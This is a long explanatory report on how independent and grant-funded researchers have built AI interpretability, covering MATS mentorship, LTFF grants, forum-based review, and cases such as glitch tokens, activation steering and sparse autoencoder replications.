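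Once the research starts, each pair meets with Nanda for an hour and a half a week, or 18 hours over 12 weeks, and gets some help over Slack. He thinks this little time can help a lot because beginners can do the coding and run the experiments, which take up most of a researcher's day. They need more help with choosing a good problem, designing an experiment that would settle it, and noticing a dead end. Nanda calls this judgement research taste. It takes a long time to learn because the feedback is so poor, but a supervisor who has it can apply it quickly in a weekly conversation. Past scholars told him that he is good at finding holes in an argument, can be blunt, and expects people to work independently.

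Nanda's judgement also steers what newcomers study. He offers a long list of problems and says which he likes. By 2025 he was "fairly pessimistic" about reverse-engineering a network completely. He described sparse autoencoders as useful but said it is easy to waste effort on them when a simpler method would do, and he advised applicants to try the obvious thing first. His 2026 stream allows research that never looks inside the model, such as reading and editing the reasoning it writes out. Two years earlier, the people he taught heard lectures that presented sparse autoencoders as one of the field's core techniques.

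### Joseph Bloom changes direction

Bloom, a computational biologist, received funding before he had a supervisor. In 2023 he was living on a grant through Manifund, most of it from two donors, to study decision transformers, which learn from recordings of an agent's moves and rewards to predict the next move. His model operated in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment made of squares. He hoped such a small model could stand in for a language model, and that working out how it represented its goals would help people detect unwanted goals in larger systems.

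He and Bailey first looked for circuits, the components that together carry out a computation. Several attempts failed. The processing was spread across much of the network, which makes a circuit hard to trace. Bloom had also taken some ideas from earlier work about how superposition depends on a network's capacity, and these proved partly wrong. The model overlapped its features heavily even though it had plenty of room. In October 2023 the two published a more modest result. They had located some of the model's internal representations of the gridworld and could change them.

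Bloom then worked with Matthew Watkins on how language models spell. A language model receives tokens rather than individual letters, yet it can often spell. Bloom and Watkins found that GPT-J, an open model, stores information about a word's letters along directions in the vector for its token, and that they could edit this information. When they deleted the information about a letter, GPT-J predicted other letters from later in the same word, to a degree that depended on how far those letters were from the start. Bloom concluded that researchers can identify a concept inside a model and still not know what will happen when they alter it.

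He told his funders that progress in the first part of the grant had been slower than he expected, that other people's work might have made some of his redundant, and that he did not feel he could claim to have moved interpretability or alignment forward much. He had bet that language models would be harder to interpret than they turned out to be. His two posts on the LessWrong forum attracted little interest. Researchers he consulted were positive about the work but suggested that its pace might be a reason to change course.

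Sparse autoencoders had arrived that autumn, and Bloom compared their importance to that of DNA sequencing in cell biology. His grant was for other work, so he asked the two donors and Nanda, whose MATS stream he was joining, whether he could switch. All three agreed. By early 2024 he had spent two months on the new method and written his own training library, which he used to make the GPT-2 dictionaries he later released.

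Bloom says Nanda backed the change, but it is not clear whether Nanda proposed it. A researcher who reads the literature might well have made the same move that winter without a mentor. The timing is also consistent with Nanda's training having played a part. MATS says the curriculum for his trainees in that cohort included lectures on sparse autoencoders and a reading group on *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's paper about them.

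The effect of supervision is clearer in Bloom's next work. He had been studying how one small model represented its goals, and now he tested the new tool itself. He asked whether its reconstructions kept all the information the model used, and whether the pressure towards few active features distorted the concepts that came out. Nanda also expected a paper by the end, whereas Bloom had published his earlier results as forum posts. The mentorship did not change Bloom's income. He turned down MATS's stipend and its offer to pay for his flights because he had the Manifund money and another six months of funding from Lightspeed Grants.

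Bloom's donors let him drop the models that the grant was for, apparently without objecting, which is an advantage of a personal grant over a post on someone else's project. But they did not provide anyone to tell him a few months earlier that the circuit work was not making progress, so he had to seek out that opinion himself.

In *Reflections on My First Year of AI Safety Research*, Bailey's main lesson from the same period is that he made many mistakes and learned from them. Bloom has since endorsed MATS as the best way to learn quickly and build a network. MATS uses the remark in its advertising, where criticism would be unlikely to appear.

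### After the mentor leaves

The MATS extension best shows what happens when researchers have less supervision. In 2024 it lasted from April to July, and 36 of the 50 people who applied got in. Many of them were from Bloom's cohort. MATS considered the mentor's endorsement, a research plan and whether the applicant had other funding, generally from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. It treated a grant as an outside opinion on the research, so the funders in effect helped decide who stayed on.

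Most participants liked the freedom of the MATS extension. Ten weeks had been enough to start a project but not to finish it, and the extension gave them time to write it up. Sara Price thought the extension was the most valuable part of MATS because it left more time to explore independently and to work with people from other streams. But mentors were around less, and some participants felt isolated. Of those surveyed, equal numbers thought their output had fallen short of their goals, met them and exceeded them. Nearly half of the 36 worked remotely.

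To cope with working alone, they advise successors to plan for the mentor's absence, agree beforehand how much help to expect, find collaborators early, and talk to people in the office even if it feels awkward. Some needed very little support. For others, a weekly conversation with a research manager (a member of MATS staff who follows the project without directing it) mattered more than it had in the main programme, because they had less support of other kinds.

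Someone on a personal grant after MATS also loses their manager. Nobody is obliged to read drafts or ask why an experiment failed, and a funder typically hears about the work at renewal, six months later. The researcher can now choose the problem, which the mentor usually shaped at MATS, but risks choosing badly and finding out late. Losing colleagues can also waste time. Even at MATS, where staff are responsible for making introductions, nobody introduced one group of new scholars to the earlier scholar whose research they were extending. MATS estimates that an introduction would have saved several weeks.

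A shared office can make up for some of this. *Retrospective*, a first-hand account by a researcher who had left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety organisation, describes enjoying ten-hour days at ARENA. The researcher talked through half-formed ideas with other participants and with people from the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), whose office they shared. None of these people was a supervisor, but over a few weeks the conversations turned the ideas into a research project on how stable a model's alignment is.

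The LTFF compared independent research with a university course when Gabriel Mukobi applied for $40,680 towards nine months of a master's degree in computer science at Stanford. Zhang and colleagues report that the fund's managers compared him with the typical MATS graduate who only just cleared the fund's bar. They counted a university's companionship and mental health safeguards in his favour, though they thought these were better for master's students than for doctoral students. It also helped that Mukobi already knew Stanford and that the degree would be useful if he later wanted a doctorate or a job in policy.

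The advantage of independent research was mentorship. People in the MATS extension had closer guidance on alignment than Mukobi was likely to get in a master's program, though that advantage lasts only while the mentor stays involved. Some managers remained unsure whether the fund should pay for master's degrees. Mukobi finished a term early, so did not need the whole grant. The comparison rests on the managers' judgement of one strong applicant, whom they also considered more self-motivated than the median MATS graduate, so it cannot show how most people would do on either path.

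Some people do well without this kind of support. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (boristhebrave, 2025) describes a sabbatical spent on independent projects in several areas, including sparse autoencoders. Some produced useful results, and he dropped the others quickly and published what was worth saying about the failures. He was not living on a grant and had no proposal to follow, which makes it much easier to abandon a project early.

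It is hard to know how many researchers prefer to work this way. In the winter of 2023–24, 24 per cent of MATS scholars said they might otherwise have been doing alignment research without a mentor, but they had all just competed for a mentor. In the 2024 extension, nearly everyone who answered the survey hoped to join an existing safety organisation. About five months after the extension ended, a third of those who answered a follow-up were doing independent research, and several people said they were between jobs or working alone while they looked for a permanent job.

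### Fellowships in place of grants

MATS now pays for its 6- to 12-month extension itself instead of relying on outside money, and about three quarters of fellows continue into it, according to MATS (2026). A graduate who would have applied to the LTFF for a grant in 2023 can now stay on with a stipend, a manager and some contact with the mentor. The extension has probably replaced more personal grants than any fellowship run by an AI company has.

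The companies have opened programmes of their own. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* describes the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get a monthly stipend, support for computing and mentoring from OpenAI staff. They can work remotely or at a desk in Berkeley at Constellation, a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. They must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. OpenAI asks applicants for references but requires no particular degree.

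The terms are less attractive to interpretability researchers than they look. OpenAI's priorities include safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents, but not interpretability. Fellows receive API credits for OpenAI's models but have no access to its internal systems. Such an API returns a model's output but generally not its activations, so anyone wanting to train a sparse autoencoder would have to use an open model, as Bloom did.

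The fixed calendar is another difference. People who applied by the 3 May deadline could wait until 25 July for an answer and until mid-September to begin. The LTFF had no deadlines and usually answered sooner.

Such fellowships are also hard to get. Anthropic's fellows programme took about 1.6 per cent of more than 2,000 applicants, according to a roadmap for newcomers that Larkin cites. The LTFF had accepted about one applicant in five, although the two pools surely differed.

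The closest replacement for the personal grant is the MATS Residency, which MATS announced in August 2026 for researchers with their own long-term agenda. It lasts 6 to 24 months and pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, at least about twice the annual rate of Smith's stipend, with benefits and no preset limit on computing. Residents must spend at least a third of their time in a MATS office. MATS will also have them agree on a plan at the start that includes holding one another to account, which addresses much of the complaint about working alone.

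The Residency pays its researchers a salary, which makes them employees, so they are not "independent" as defined here, even though they choose their own problems. It will take at most 30 people a year across all of AI safety. The personal grant remains for people whom none of these programmes suits because they cannot move to Berkeley or London, want to work part-time, or have an idea that no mentor has asked for. Bloom started with an idea of the last kind, his gridworld project.

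## What do they publish, and who checks it?

Grantees first publish most of their results as posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety, or on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical work whose moderators also copy over posts from LessWrong. The first outsider to look for mistakes is often a reader they don't know. If a result seems worth more effort, they write a preprint, a paper put online without waiting for a journal or conference to accept it. Some then submit it to a workshop or to one of the main machine learning conferences. ICLR, one of those conferences, accepted the 2023 sparse autoencoder paper for its 2024 meeting.

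Forum readers can comment within hours, and if the authors share code or a trained model, readers can test it themselves. But nobody has to read a post, as Bloom found with his gridworld work. Preprint servers turn away unsuitable submissions but do not review the science. Writing a preprint still helps, because outsiders will expect a comparison with earlier methods. Conference reviewers have to give reasons and can reject a paper, but they are usually unpaid, have several papers to read and seldom run the code.

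### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The paper lists Nanda, Tom Lieberum and Jess Smith as independent researchers, and Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt as being at the University of California, Berkeley. Its acknowledgements name many people but no funder, so it is unclear whether grants funded the three independent researchers. Nanda credits mentorship from Anthropic's interpretability team, where he had spent time, with making the investigation possible.

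The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. In arithmetic modulo 5, for example, if each unit is 72 degrees, 3 sits at 216 degrees and 4 at 288. Their sum is 504 degrees, which is the same position as 144 degrees, where 2 sits. This is correct because 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2.

The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, and its attention and MLP layers combine them with two school identities:

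cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then scores every candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. In the small example, 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81.

With 113 candidates, the right answer stands out less, because it scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. The network solves this by using five circles at once, on which adding 1 to a number rotates it by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a turn. If the five scores are weighted equally, they sum to 5 for the right answer and to about −2 for the number next to it.

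Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output sharply raised its loss, a measure of error, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Replacing the activity of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with the trigonometric formula raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Blocking the ten directions that carry the five sines and cosines raised it to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing, at about 4.73.

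The task interested them because small networks learn it in an odd way called grokking. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered those perfectly but did badly on the rest for about 10,000 passes through the data, then quickly became almost perfect on them too. Because the group knew the five frequencies, it could track the trigonometric method inside the network long before the method affected the test results. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised the answers, and over the next 8,000 it built the trigonometric method. Then weight decay, a training rule that penalises large weights, removed the memorised answers, and performance on unseen pairs jumped.

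The group published a notebook with the code and the trained models, so readers could repeat these tests. The explanation holds for this network but not for every network that learns the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes follow-up work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms. Networks with a single MLP layer and no attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers in the task, which would be 56 here instead of five. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the analysis to other operations, calls Fourier transforms "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". Nanda and colleagues had themselves warned that the work took a lot of manual effort and that their measures applied only to small networks on one task.

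It has still become a standard example of a full explanation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses it as a case study of how networks learn algorithms.

### Glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) did their best-known work in two months at MATS, then called SERI MATS. MATS lists both as fellows, so its stipend probably paid for the research. They studied the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, the vectors that represent each token as it enters the model. They grouped nearby tokens into clusters and looked up the token closest to each cluster's centre, expecting it to sum up the cluster's meaning. The same few strange strings kept appearing, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

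They then searched for every token of this kind by asking a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. Pattern matching removed those it repeated correctly, which left a few thousand. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and discarded all but 374. Of those, 241 were just awkward fragments, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT turned into "physics". The other 133 or so were odder. GPT-3 responded to some of them with evasions, insults or ominous jokes, and sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt at a setting that should have made its output repeatable.

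Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from one collection of web text and trained the models on another, more carefully filtered one, so some tokens would have barely appeared in training. Readers supported this explanation and improved on it, and one traced several of the strings to a list of usernames on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Another reader pointed out a flaw in the evidence from the clusters. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to choose its next word, so training moves the vectors of unused tokens towards values that stop the model from ever predicting them. The reader believed GPT-3 had two separate matrices, so the clusters would be weak evidence about it. A third reader replied that GPT-J has separate matrices and the same vocabulary, which made it suitable for checking the idea.

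In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported that the pattern that had led them to the odd tokens did not hold in every model. The odd tokens lie close to the centre of the whole vocabulary in GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, but in GPT-2-XL they are among the farthest from it. The researchers also credited a commenter with explaining why the odd tokens seemed close to everything, a known effect in spaces with many dimensions.

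One commenter on the post did not "understand the fuss" and suspected that the cause was uninteresting and perhaps already well understood. Another wrote that people who find new kinds of AI breakages "should be cherished and cultivated" and offered to look for funding for the two researchers. Others noted that a second method in the post, which searches for prompts that force a chosen output, resembled a 2019 academic paper on adversarial triggers. A conference reviewer would probably have asked for a comparison with that paper before publication.

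Researchers used the discovery without waiting for a formal paper. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes prompting several OpenAI models with the tokens and using similarities in their strange answers to work out which base model each had come from. *AnomaLLMy* (2024), a preprint on detecting such tokens automatically, cites the pair's clustering method first among earlier work. MATS lists the post under Rumbelow's other surname, as Cooper and Watkins, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, and counts 18 citations. The problem appeared to have been fixed in ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, but it has since appeared in other models. In January 2025, Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* pointed readers to new examples in two Chinese models.

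### A bug found overnight

In February 2024 Bloom published his GPT-2 dictionaries on the Alignment Forum. He reported that training them had become much quicker and attributed much of the speedup to ghost gradients, an Anthropic technique for reviving dead features.

A dead feature cannot recover by ordinary training. The encoder computes a number u for each feature and passes it through a ReLU. If u is negative on every input, the feature's strength is always zero. A slight change to the weights leaves it at zero, so training gives no signal about which change would help.

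Ghost gradients add a term to the loss that applies only to dead features, those that have been inactive for a long time (5,000 training steps in Bloom's case). For these features, the code replaces ReLU(u) with exp(u), which is always positive and rises whenever u does. The added term shrinks as the dead features better match the unexplained error, the part of the activation vector that the autoencoder has failed to rebuild, so training gradually brings them back into use.

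A day after the post appeared, Bloom added a note at the top because a reader had noticed that his code calculated exp(ReLU(u)) instead of exp(u). The extra term was meant to push u upwards for dead features. For a dead feature with u = −2, exp(u) is about 0.14 and increases if u does. But ReLU turns every negative u into 0, so Bloom's code gave exp(0) = 1 for all of them, and the term could not push u upwards.

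Bloom then ran ablations, experiments that change one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. The dictionaries were still quite good, but ghost gradients did not explain why so few of their features were dead. He had also cut the dictionaries from about 50,000 features to 25,000, and smaller dictionaries have fewer dead features, which had hidden the bug. With the code corrected, ghost gradients did reduce the number of dead features, and he promised to update his training library.

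Nanda and Arthur Conmy had given Bloom feedback on the work, but the error was still there at publication. That is not very surprising, because a mentor mostly sees plots and results, and these looked good.

Another exchange under the same post took longer to settle. A reader loaded two of the dictionaries, ran separate evaluation code, and found that GPT-2 predicted text far worse with them than Bloom had reported (a loss of 5.95 for one layer, against his 3.33). They ruled out various causes before Logan Smith traced the difference to passage length. Bloom had trained and tested on passages of 128 tokens, while the reader had used longer ones, on which the dictionaries did badly. When the reader limited the test to 128 tokens, the results matched Bloom's.

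The reader had also spotted a mistake in how Bloom calculated the share of variance the dictionaries explained. Bloom agreed, and the corrected figures were close to the originals. The length problem was a real limitation that nobody could have found by reading the post alone. Finding it took someone willing to write code for a stranger's project and another grantee interested enough to join in.

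Forum corrections can leave the original error in place, though. The notes at the top of Bloom's post explain the bug, but the text further down still attributes the low number of dead features to ghost gradients, so a reader who skipped to the results would get the original explanation.

### From forum post to paper

In 2023 the LTFF granted Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn finished forum posts into academic papers. The posts described how to steer a language model by adding a vector to its activations, and how a maze-solving network represents its goal.

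*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) had mixed funding. It lists Alexander Turner and David Udell as independent researchers, and the LTFF had approved a year-long stipend for Turner that April. The other five authors give affiliations that include Anthropic, MATS and the University of Bristol.

Their method, Activation Addition, needs only a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researcher runs both through the model, records the residual stream at a chosen layer and subtracts one record from the other. The difference is a steering vector. While the model processes a user's prompt, the researcher adds a multiple of that vector to the residual stream at the same layer:

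h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Here h is the residual stream for the user's prompt, h₊ and h₋ are the residual streams recorded for the two contrasting prompts, and c sets the strength. The method doesn't change the model's weights. Given the opening "I hate you because", GPT-2-XL normally continued with an insult, but with the "Love" vector it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

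Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer made GPT-2-XL mention weddings in more than 90 per cent of its completions, compared with about 2 per cent without it. The vector barely affected the model's answers to 29,774 factual prompts. The results are also evidence about how the model works, because if adding a direction makes a model write about love, the model must be using that direction, at least for the prompts the group tried. The paper also lists examples of vectors that failed.

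Zhang and colleagues write that the LTFF paid for the conversion because its managers thought the research was good, and that criticism from academics would make alignment work more rigorous and might attract mainstream machine learning researchers to it. The managers also wanted to test whether outside writers could do the conversion cheaply, without taking much time from senior researchers, many of whom had little academic experience. One concern was that better steering could make AI systems more profitable and so speed up their development. Zhang guessed that the fund had made the right decision but called such judgements a work in progress.

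Gavin Leech of the University of Bristol was the outside writer on the steering paper. Turner credited him as "Technical writer" when announcing it. By the October 2024 version, his listed contributions also included new experiments, a formal statement of the algorithm and a review of earlier research, so turning a good forum post into a paper evidently took more than a change of style.

Turning the forum post into a paper improved the evidence. The post had relied heavily on striking examples, and the paper discloses that the authors picked the most compelling of three attempts for each. To check that their settings had not put the unsteered model at a disadvantage, they asked an outsider who did not know those settings to find the best ones for it. They reran the examples with the outsider's settings, and all of them still worked. *ActAdd*, the forum announcement of the paper, also reports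 that the method adds proportionally less running time as models get larger.

The paper's comparisons with rival methods are less convincing than its abstract suggests. It claims the best result yet for turning negative film reviews positive, with a success rate of 66.9 per cent. That result used Llama 3, while the main rival, PREADD, scored 62.4 per cent with an older model, OPT. With OPT, Activation Addition scored 56.4 per cent, though its text was much more fluent. For turning positive reviews negative, the paper acknowledges only one better method, whose text is much less fluent. But its table shows that FUDGE also did better, succeeding 53.2 per cent of the time to Activation Addition's 43.2, with almost the same fluency. A conference reviewer would probably find these problems, which a forum reader enjoying the examples might miss.

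LTFF funding led to two preprints, one on steering and one on the maze network, but Zhang and colleagues believed in 2024 that no journal or conference had yet published either. The October 2024 version of the steering paper thanks an anonymous reviewer for the International Conference on Machine Learning, so it was presumably submitted there, but it lists no publication venue.

The idea did pass peer review in a later form. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, averages the difference over many pairs of examples instead of relying on one. Turner was a co-author, and the paper appeared in the proceedings of a leading computational linguistics conference in 2024. Other researchers still cite the original preprint, as *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) does. Because anyone can try the method in an afternoon, whether it works seems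 to matter more than formal acceptance.

Researchers sometimes still disagree about a paper after a conference accepts it. ICLR's reviewers accepted the 2023 sparse autoencoder paper, but a senior figure in AI safety told the LTFF that it did not offer enough evidence for other researchers to build on, while Anthropic's paper on the same method did. Zhang found the objection plausible but was not fully convinced.

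## What did they add to the early study of superposition?

The method in the 2023 sparse autoencoder paper came from the startup Conjecture, not from the grantees. Elhage and colleagues set out the problem in September 2022 with their toy models of superposition. That December, Conjecture employees Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed sparse autoencoders as the remedy in an interim report on the Alignment Forum. People on personal grants started later, by repeating Conjecture's experiment.

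### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so nobody can check directly whether an autoencoder has found them. Conjecture avoided this problem by making artificial activations from features its staff had chosen. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. For each data point they switched on about five on average, gave each a random strength between 0 and 1, and added up the results. They also made some features much more common than others and some pairs likely to appear together, because they expected this of real features.

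They then trained an autoencoder on the sums alone. It was close to the version that Cunningham and colleagues later used, but with a separate decoder matrix whose columns, the learned directions, had length one. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge thought it might well rebuild the data accurately from some other set of directions. To test this they used the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For true features f₁ to fₕ and learned directions dⱼ, it is

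MMCS = (1/h) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

For each true feature, one finds its highest cosine similarity with any learned direction, then averages these values over the true features. The maximum is needed because an autoencoder may learn the features in any order.

Suppose the true features are the three arrows of the triangle, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the autoencoder has learned arrows at 0, 110 and 180 degrees.

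| True feature | Cosine with 0° | Cosine with 110° | Cosine with 180° | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | −0.34 | −1 | 1 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 240° | −0.5 | −0.64 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The MMCS is (1 + 0.98 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.83. The autoencoder has found one feature exactly and another nearly. Its arrow at 180 degrees lies halfway between two true features, which could happen if those two usually appeared together. A fourth learned arrow at 240 degrees would raise the score to 0.99. The stray arrow at 180 would not lower the score, because the MMCS ignores surplus directions, including duplicates. The interim report lists this as one of the metric's weaknesses.

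On the artificial data, the autoencoder recovered almost all the true features for penalty coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3 and dictionaries from the correct size to eight times larger. When the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder could still rebuild the data well from the wrong directions.

Researchers can't compute this score for a real model, so they have to choose the dictionary size another way. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge looked for signs that coincided with good recovery on the artificial data. Dead features almost never appeared in dictionaries of 512 entries or fewer but became common when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong, so a researcher could enlarge the dictionary until they appeared. As the penalty rose, the reconstruction error stayed roughly level and then jumped, and settings on the level stretch recovered the features well. This pattern was more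 useful for choosing the penalty than the dictionary size.

They also compared dictionaries with one another, reasoning that two dictionaries that had both found the true features should agree, since there are many ways to learn the wrong directions but only one way to learn the right ones. They computed the MMCS between each dictionary and the larger ones, treating the smaller dictionary as the true features, and the score was highest near the settings they knew to be right. But a dictionary with 256 entries might learn only the 256 most common features. Each would have a match in a larger dictionary, so the score would be high even if the smaller dictionary had missed half the features.

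None of these signs gave a clear answer on a real model. The group trained its own six-layer language model, with 31 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and ran autoencoders on its MLP activations. Dictionaries of different sizes mostly learned different directions. In one typical layer, even the largest dictionaries had no dead features, which suggested more than 100,000 features, or about 400 for each dimension of the residual stream. The group told readers to take this estimate "with a very heavy pinch of salt". If it was right, training the dictionaries for a large model might cost more than training the model.

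Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because many readers took it too seriously. Sharkey also strongly suspected that the group had not trained the autoencoders for long enough. In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge present further work from January and February 2023. On a tiny model with a 16-dimensional residual stream, the results looked much more like those on the artificial data.

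### Comments and replications

Some of the most useful criticism of the interim report came in the comments below it. A researcher at Anthropic wrote that a group there had recently been doing very similar work. The group's artificial data were simpler, with features that were equally common and unrelated to each other, and it had not tried counting dead features or comparing dictionaries of different sizes. It could see a clear bend in the loss at the right dictionary size on artificial data but had found none on real data, so both companies were stuck on the same problem.

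Other readers questioned the artificial data. Ryan Greenblatt asked why every feature had the same range of strengths and suggested training a small network to create the superposition instead of drawing directions at random. Tom Lieberum pointed out that the data had only twice as many features as dimensions, so the features interfered with each other much less than they probably do in a language model. Sharkey agreed that this probably explained much of the mismatch, though Lieberum later became less sure of part of the argument.

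Charlie Steiner noticed diagonal lines in the plots, which suggested that larger dictionaries needed a proportionally stronger penalty. This was odd, because adding useless entries to a dictionary does not change how much the loss rises when a useful one is removed, so the penalty should become too strong at the same point. Steiner asked whether the code was dividing the penalty by the number of entries, and it was. For the same activation strengths, the penalty on a dictionary eight times larger was only an eighth as large, so the coefficient had to be eight times higher to have the same effect. Sharkey defended this at the time as a practical choice, but later called it "pretty silly".

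Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith published their first replication in 2023, before joining MATS that summer. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeats Conjecture's experiment on artificial data and compares the plots with the originals. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had also replicated the result, so it was not in much doubt. The code was more valuable than another confirmation, because Conjecture's was proprietary and Cunningham and Smith put theirs on GitHub for anyone to extend.

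Their second post, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, appeared a couple of weeks later. They trained a six-layer transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream and ran autoencoders on its 128 MLP neurons. They confirmed the main results of Conjecture's update and traced the diagonal lines to the division in the loss. Once they removed it, one penalty coefficient worked for a wide range of dictionary sizes. The interim report had warned that researchers would need to search over size and penalty together, which takes far more compute than searching over each alone. Sharkey recalls that Smith identified the problem.

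Cunningham and Smith also showed in the second post that an average such as the MMCS can mislead. They plotted the highest cosine for each feature separately and found two groups. Some features had an almost identical counterpart in a larger dictionary. Others scored around 0.25 to 0.4, the range that random directions gave in a simulation by Robert Huben. Suppose that 450 of a dictionary's 512 features match at 0.95 and the rest score 0.3, for an average of 0.87. If a dictionary of 2,048 has 800 matches at 0.95 and the rest again score 0.3, its average is only 0.55, even though it has 350 more features that another dictionary confirms. These counts are invented, but the real dictionaries behaved in this way. Part of the fall in the average, which had looked like a failure of the method, came from a growing number of entries that had learned nothing, many of which never activated.

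Cunningham and Smith also estimated that a typical feature effectively used about 85 of the MLP's 128 neurons, slightly more than a random direction would. This did not fit well with accounts of superposition that predict each feature should involve only a few neurons, so that the ReLU can filter out interference. The features often looked interpretable, including one that responded to letters used as variables in equations. But the researchers declined to draw conclusions before comparing features with single neurons. They made that comparison on larger models in the paper that followed.

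The artificial-data post was almost entirely replication, and the small-transformer post was perhaps half. The second post's new parts helped other people use the method but did not change it. Sharkey guessed that the interim report had saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months, and credited Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, rough results. The replications, which corrected that work and made it more accessible, probably saved less. They were also cheap, because Smith already had a stipend and Cunningham's came only in October 2023.

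### Attention heads and modularity

Attention heads in a transformer can share work, as neurons can. If a model has two heads and three jobs, head A might do job 1 and half of job 3, while head B does job 2 and the other half of job 3. Removing either head then damages two jobs, and neither head has a single clear purpose. Researchers call this attention-head superposition. Sharkey listed it among the problems that the sparse autoencoders of 2023 did not solve satisfactorily.

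Bilal Chughtai received his first LTFF stipend in August 2023 to work on this problem with Alan Cooney and publish a conference paper. Chris Mathwin received one in January 2024 to study attention after MATS, and in particular to find a suitable unit for analysing it, since a head may not be one. Keith Wynroe received his a month later for further study and to continue projects from MATS, which the record does not name. The three grants total just under $99,000. The fund backed an open question early, when most of the excitement was about sparse autoencoders, but I can't tell from the list whether the work succeeded. In the payout report, Zhang and colleagues describe outcomes for only a few highlighted grants, which do not include these three.

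In May 2023 the LTFF funded more theoretical work by Lucius Bushnaq and Avery Griffin, awarding them $32,002 and $32,000 for four months' work on "formalisms for modularity in neural networks". A network is modular if it divides into parts that do most of their computation internally and pass little to each other. Such a network would be much easier to explain, because one could study each part separately. Superposition makes the parts hard to identify, because two unrelated computations may use the same neurons. A map of which neurons are connected would then show one group where there are really two modules. A formalism would define a module precisely enough to judge whether one way of dividing a network is better than another.

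### Computing with overlapping features

A network also has to calculate with the features it stores. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the network compresses features and then unpacks them, with almost no calculation in between. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues proved that a network can calculate with overlapping features and produce far more results than it has neurons.

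"Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition", presented at a 2024 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, offered new theory, but there is no record connecting it to a personal grant. Kaarel Hänni was affiliated with Cadenza Labs and Caltech, and Jake Mendel worked at Apollo Research. Lawrence Chan gave a Berkeley address and had been a part-time guest manager at the LTFF. Dmitry Vaintrob listed no affiliation, and the body of the paper names no funder, so it is unclear who paid Vaintrob.

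The task is to take m features, each present (1) or absent (0), and work out for every pair whether both are present. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair to compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise.

Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features. The neuron counts how many features in its subset are present, subtracts 1, and sets negative results to zero. To find out whether features A and B are both present, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. Suppose there are 20 such neurons, and a third feature, C, is connected to one of them.

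| Features present | Output of 19 neurons | Output of the neuron that also reads C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 2 | 1.05 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| C only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average is never more than 0.05 from the right answer. This method works only if few features are present at once, as with storage in superposition. If dozens of features were present, most neurons would count several of them, and the averages would be unreliable.

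If each connection exists with probability 1 in 20, a pair of features in a network of 8,000 neurons will share 20 neurons on average (8,000 × 1/20 × 1/20). So 8,000 neurons can roughly replace 499,500. By chance, some pairs will share fewer neurons, or share more of them with a third feature, so guaranteeing the result for every pair requires a wider network.

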